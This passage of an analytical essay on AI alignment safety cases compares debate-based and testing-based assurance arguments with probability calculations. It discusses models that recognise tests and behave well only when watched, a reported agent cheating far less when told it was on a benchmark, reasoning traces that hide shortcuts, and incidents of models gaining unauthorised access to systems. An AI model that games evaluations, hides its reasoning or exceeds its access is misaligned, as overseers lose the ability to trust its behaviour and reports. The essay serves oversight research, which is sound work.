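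The debate case leads only if dependence is strong in both cases. If its premises are independent while the tests and audits overlap completely, the testing case leads by 70% to 65.6%. If the debate premises are fully dependent while the tests and audits are independent, the testing case leads by 91% to 90%. A weighted average of the two columns can crudely represent partial dependence. With the same weights for both cases, they tie at about 79% when the fully dependent column gets 56% of the weight.

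The premises of the debate case are probably somewhat dependent on each other. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent isn't extremely superhuman. They use this assumption to argue both that the agent can't manipulate its own training, which supports premise 1, and that it can do little harm from the datacentre, which supports premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 both rely on the quality of the human judgement behind the rewards.

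Assessors can avoid part of the problem by stating conditional confidences. If the 90% for each later premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, the chain rule gives a 65.6% probability that all four are true, however they depend on one another. The same rule applied to the deadlines in Barrett and colleagues' cyber case. The ranking becomes unreliable when four specialists each rate one premise in isolation, which is a natural way to divide the work.

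Sometimes one case deserves more confidence than the other under every assumption about dependence. Confidence in the debate argument's conclusion can't exceed confidence in its weakest premise, while the testing case is at least as strong as the stronger of its two lines of evidence. So if confidence in premise 1 falls below 70%, the testing case is stronger. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence against exploration hacking, and conclude that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques. A figure below 70% for premise 1 therefore seems right for now, and the comparison depends on whether the tests and audits justify their 70%.

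### What a pass is worth when the model recognises the test

A misaligned model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Suppose assessors are 70% confident that a model is aligned before they test it, and that half of misaligned models would recognise the test. An aligned model would pass 98% of the time. A misaligned model would also pass 98% of the time if it recognised the test, but only 20% of the time if it didn't.

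The 30% chance of misalignment then splits into 15% for models that recognise tests and 15% for models that don't. After $n$ passes, confidence that the model is aligned is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.98^n}{0.7 \times 0.98^n + 0.15 \times 0.98^n + 0.15 \times 0.2^n} .$$

For two passes this is 0.672 / (0.672 + 0.144 + 0.006), or 82%. An assessor who ignored recognition would get 98%.

| Passes | Confidence if assessors ignore recognition | Confidence if half of misaligned models recognise tests |
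|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 82.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82.4% |

The last term in the denominator shrinks towards zero as passes accumulate, and confidence approaches 0.7 / 0.85, or 82.4%. More passes can rule out misaligned models that don't recognise the tests, but they can't distinguish misaligned models that do from aligned ones. In general, if a fraction $r$ of misaligned models recognise the tests, no number of passes can multiply the odds of alignment by more than $1/r$. With $r$ at one half, the limit is 2, while a single pass would multiply the odds by 4.9 if no model recognised the tests. To reach 95% confidence from a prior of 70%, the assessors would need $r$ to be at most about 12%.

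A failed test is still strong evidence. It would lower confidence from 70% to about 10%, because a misaligned model that doesn't recognise the test fails it 80% of the time, while an aligned model fails only 2% of the time.

The ceiling on confidence depends on the assumption that a misaligned model recognises either all the tests or none. If each test independently had a 50% chance of going unrecognised, ten passes would justify 99.7% confidence. Developers would therefore gain more from adding a different kind of test than from running more of the same kind. After a model passed two ordinary tests, passing one that no model could recognise would raise confidence from 82% to 96%.

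### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models tell tests from real use. They assembled 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked the models questions such as whether a conversation seemed to come from a benchmark. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that larger models detect tests better.

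Asking a model directly whether it is being tested should give an upper limit on how well it recognises tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. The choice of transcripts also affects the results. In one experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the writer explained 11% of the variation in scores.

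Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a property from a model's internal activity. In all six, the probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real usage, but had seen only modest effects of this on behaviour.

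These measurements make it a serious doubt that a model might recognise the test, but they don't establish the figure of one half used in the calculation. An AUROC of 0.89 isn't the share of misaligned models that would recognise a test, and recognition matters here only if it leads the model to behave better.

In the audit of Mythos 5.2, the readouts linked treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large these effects are, or of whether recognising the test makes the behaviour better or worse. Li and colleagues note that it can do either, since a model may misbehave because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences.

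*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports an informal experiment that did measure the direction. To a task that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Models evidently differ, so it is compatible with the modest effects in Sonnet 5. But if newer models respond more strongly, evidence from recognisable tests will lose value as models become more capable.

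Interpretability offers a partial remedy for models recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers suppressed or altered the internal signals of this recognition, which changed safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic tried inhibiting these signals in Claude Mythos Preview. If a model still behaves well after researchers suppress its recognition, the result is almost as good evidence as a pass on a test the model couldn't recognise, provided that the suppression worked and didn't otherwise damage the model.

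Test recognition weakens the debate case less, because the company keeps rewarding honest answers during real work, so an agent that knows it is no longer in a test still has the same incentives. This protection works only if a few bad actions between updates can't do much damage. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that where a single action could be disastrous, retraining comes too late, and premises 3 and 4 both fail.

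### When written reasoning leaves out the shortcut

Many behavioural evaluations also use the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If this reasoning contains a plan to cheat, graders can find it even when the final answer looks fine. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) questioned how complete this reasoning is, and a later result from Google shows how training can make it less complete.

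Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. By the end of the run, words associated with shortcuts were 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions were 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused this rise, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning.

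If honest solutions never come with reasoning about shortcuts, clean reasoning has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.112, or 8.9, in favour of an honest solution at the start of the run, but only 1 / 0.364, or 2.7, at the end. If a fifth of solutions used a shortcut, the chance that a solution with clean reasoning used one would rise from 2.7% to 8.3%, even though someone counting words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

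In an assurance argument, this is an undermining defeater for the evidence "the written reasoning shows how the model solved the task", though it doesn't prove that any particular model takes shortcuts. The developer can answer it by showing that no such penalty affected the model's reasoning, or by checking the solutions directly. The same doubt applies to counts of how often models mention being tested. Li and colleagues report that some models without extended reasoning mention it in under 1% of cases, yet their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it.

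### What the methods contribute

Sorting doubts by type is useful because each type calls for different work. If exploration hacking occurs, premise 1 is false and the company has to change the training. If it is unclear whether judges who are good at mathematics are also good at research, the argument needs evidence from trials on research questions. If a penalty has distorted the written reasoning, the assessors have to replace that evidence but do not need to change the conclusion yet.

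A belief network makes the assessors ask what could damage several premises at once. Even a simple table of shared causes is informative:

| Possible cause | Debate case | Testing case |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | Limited damage while training continues on real work | Passes lose much of their value, and audits of the same transcripts may too |
| The model avoids strategies that training would reward | Premise 1 false, premise 3 in doubt | Little direct effect |
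| Human judges share a bias | Premises 2 and 3 in doubt | Graders may approve bad behaviour |
| The model is far more capable than assumed | Premises 1 and 4 in doubt | The model may hide its aims from both tests and audits |

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could write a decent safety case by combining independent arguments, even if each has flaws. Using the figures for independent premises, 65.6% and 91%, the two cases together would give 97% confidence. But the last row describes a cause that could defeat both cases at once. If there is a 5% chance that this cause is present, and confidence in each case stays the same, the combination gives only 94%, doubling the remaining doubt from 3% to 6%.

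Sensitivity analysis shows where further work would help most. In the test-recognition example, going from two passes to any larger number adds less than one percentage point of confidence. Reducing the share of misaligned models that recognise tests from one half to one quarter adds about seven points after two passes. Making tests more realistic would therefore raise confidence much more than running more of them.

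Stating a threshold would also help people outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's risk categories are ultimately "a function of vibes", and asks what result would have triggered the next biological threshold. Mowshowitz still thinks the process usually leads to good decisions. But a reader who disagrees with a decision can't tell which premise to dispute unless the company explains how its conclusion depends on its premises.

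### Complaints about the methods and the best replies

The most damaging complaint is that nobody can check the probabilities against a record of failures. Aircraft engineers can learn from decades of accidents, but no AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that alignment cases address. A company's 95% confidence in its case could therefore be badly wrong without anyone finding out.

Evidence from smaller failures can fill part of the gap. If the runs were independent, the 9 unsanctioned runs out of 43 imply a true rate between about 11% and 35% for that model and set-up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a much larger search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which confirmed four incidents of unauthorised access to real systems and found no others as severe. An assessor who had predicted the frequency of such incidents could now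 check the prediction.

Researchers can also deliberately train models with hidden flaws, give them to auditors who don't know what the flaws are, and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors found the flaw in 29 such models in a row, researchers could conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the auditors detect more than 90% of flaws of that kind. Researchers could then use data to estimate the probability of a clean audit given misalignment. Deliberate flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so this reply is good but incomplete.

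Another complaint is that the number of defeaters depends on how finely people list their doubts. The debate sketch has about a dozen numbered defeaters and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists four limitations of its case on misalignment, but that doesn't make the debate case three times as doubtful. Assessors can instead compare the cases on a common list of causes, as in the table above. Neither case is stronger on every cause, since test recognition weakens the testing case more and exploration hacking weakens the debate case more. Comparing versions of one case is more decisive. For example, audits on fresh transcripts are at least as good as equally thorough audits on the transcripts that the behavioural tests already used.

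Unlisted doubts are harder to answer. Anthropic's Risk Report considers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and its conclusion depends on the claim that other pathways add little risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, finds the argument for this claim unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways. Even a search for known kinds of failure can miss some. Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which was discovered while staff were assembling material to share with METR.

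The best reply is to have outsiders search for doubts separately. Two teams reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage risk, and Anthropic's report team largely agreed with their criticisms. Separate searches also let us estimate roughly how many doubts everyone has missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many are in a second catch. If one team lists 20 serious doubts, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists, the same method gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 doubts in all. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Teams with similar training tend to notice and overlook the same doubts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so five is better treated as a minimum.
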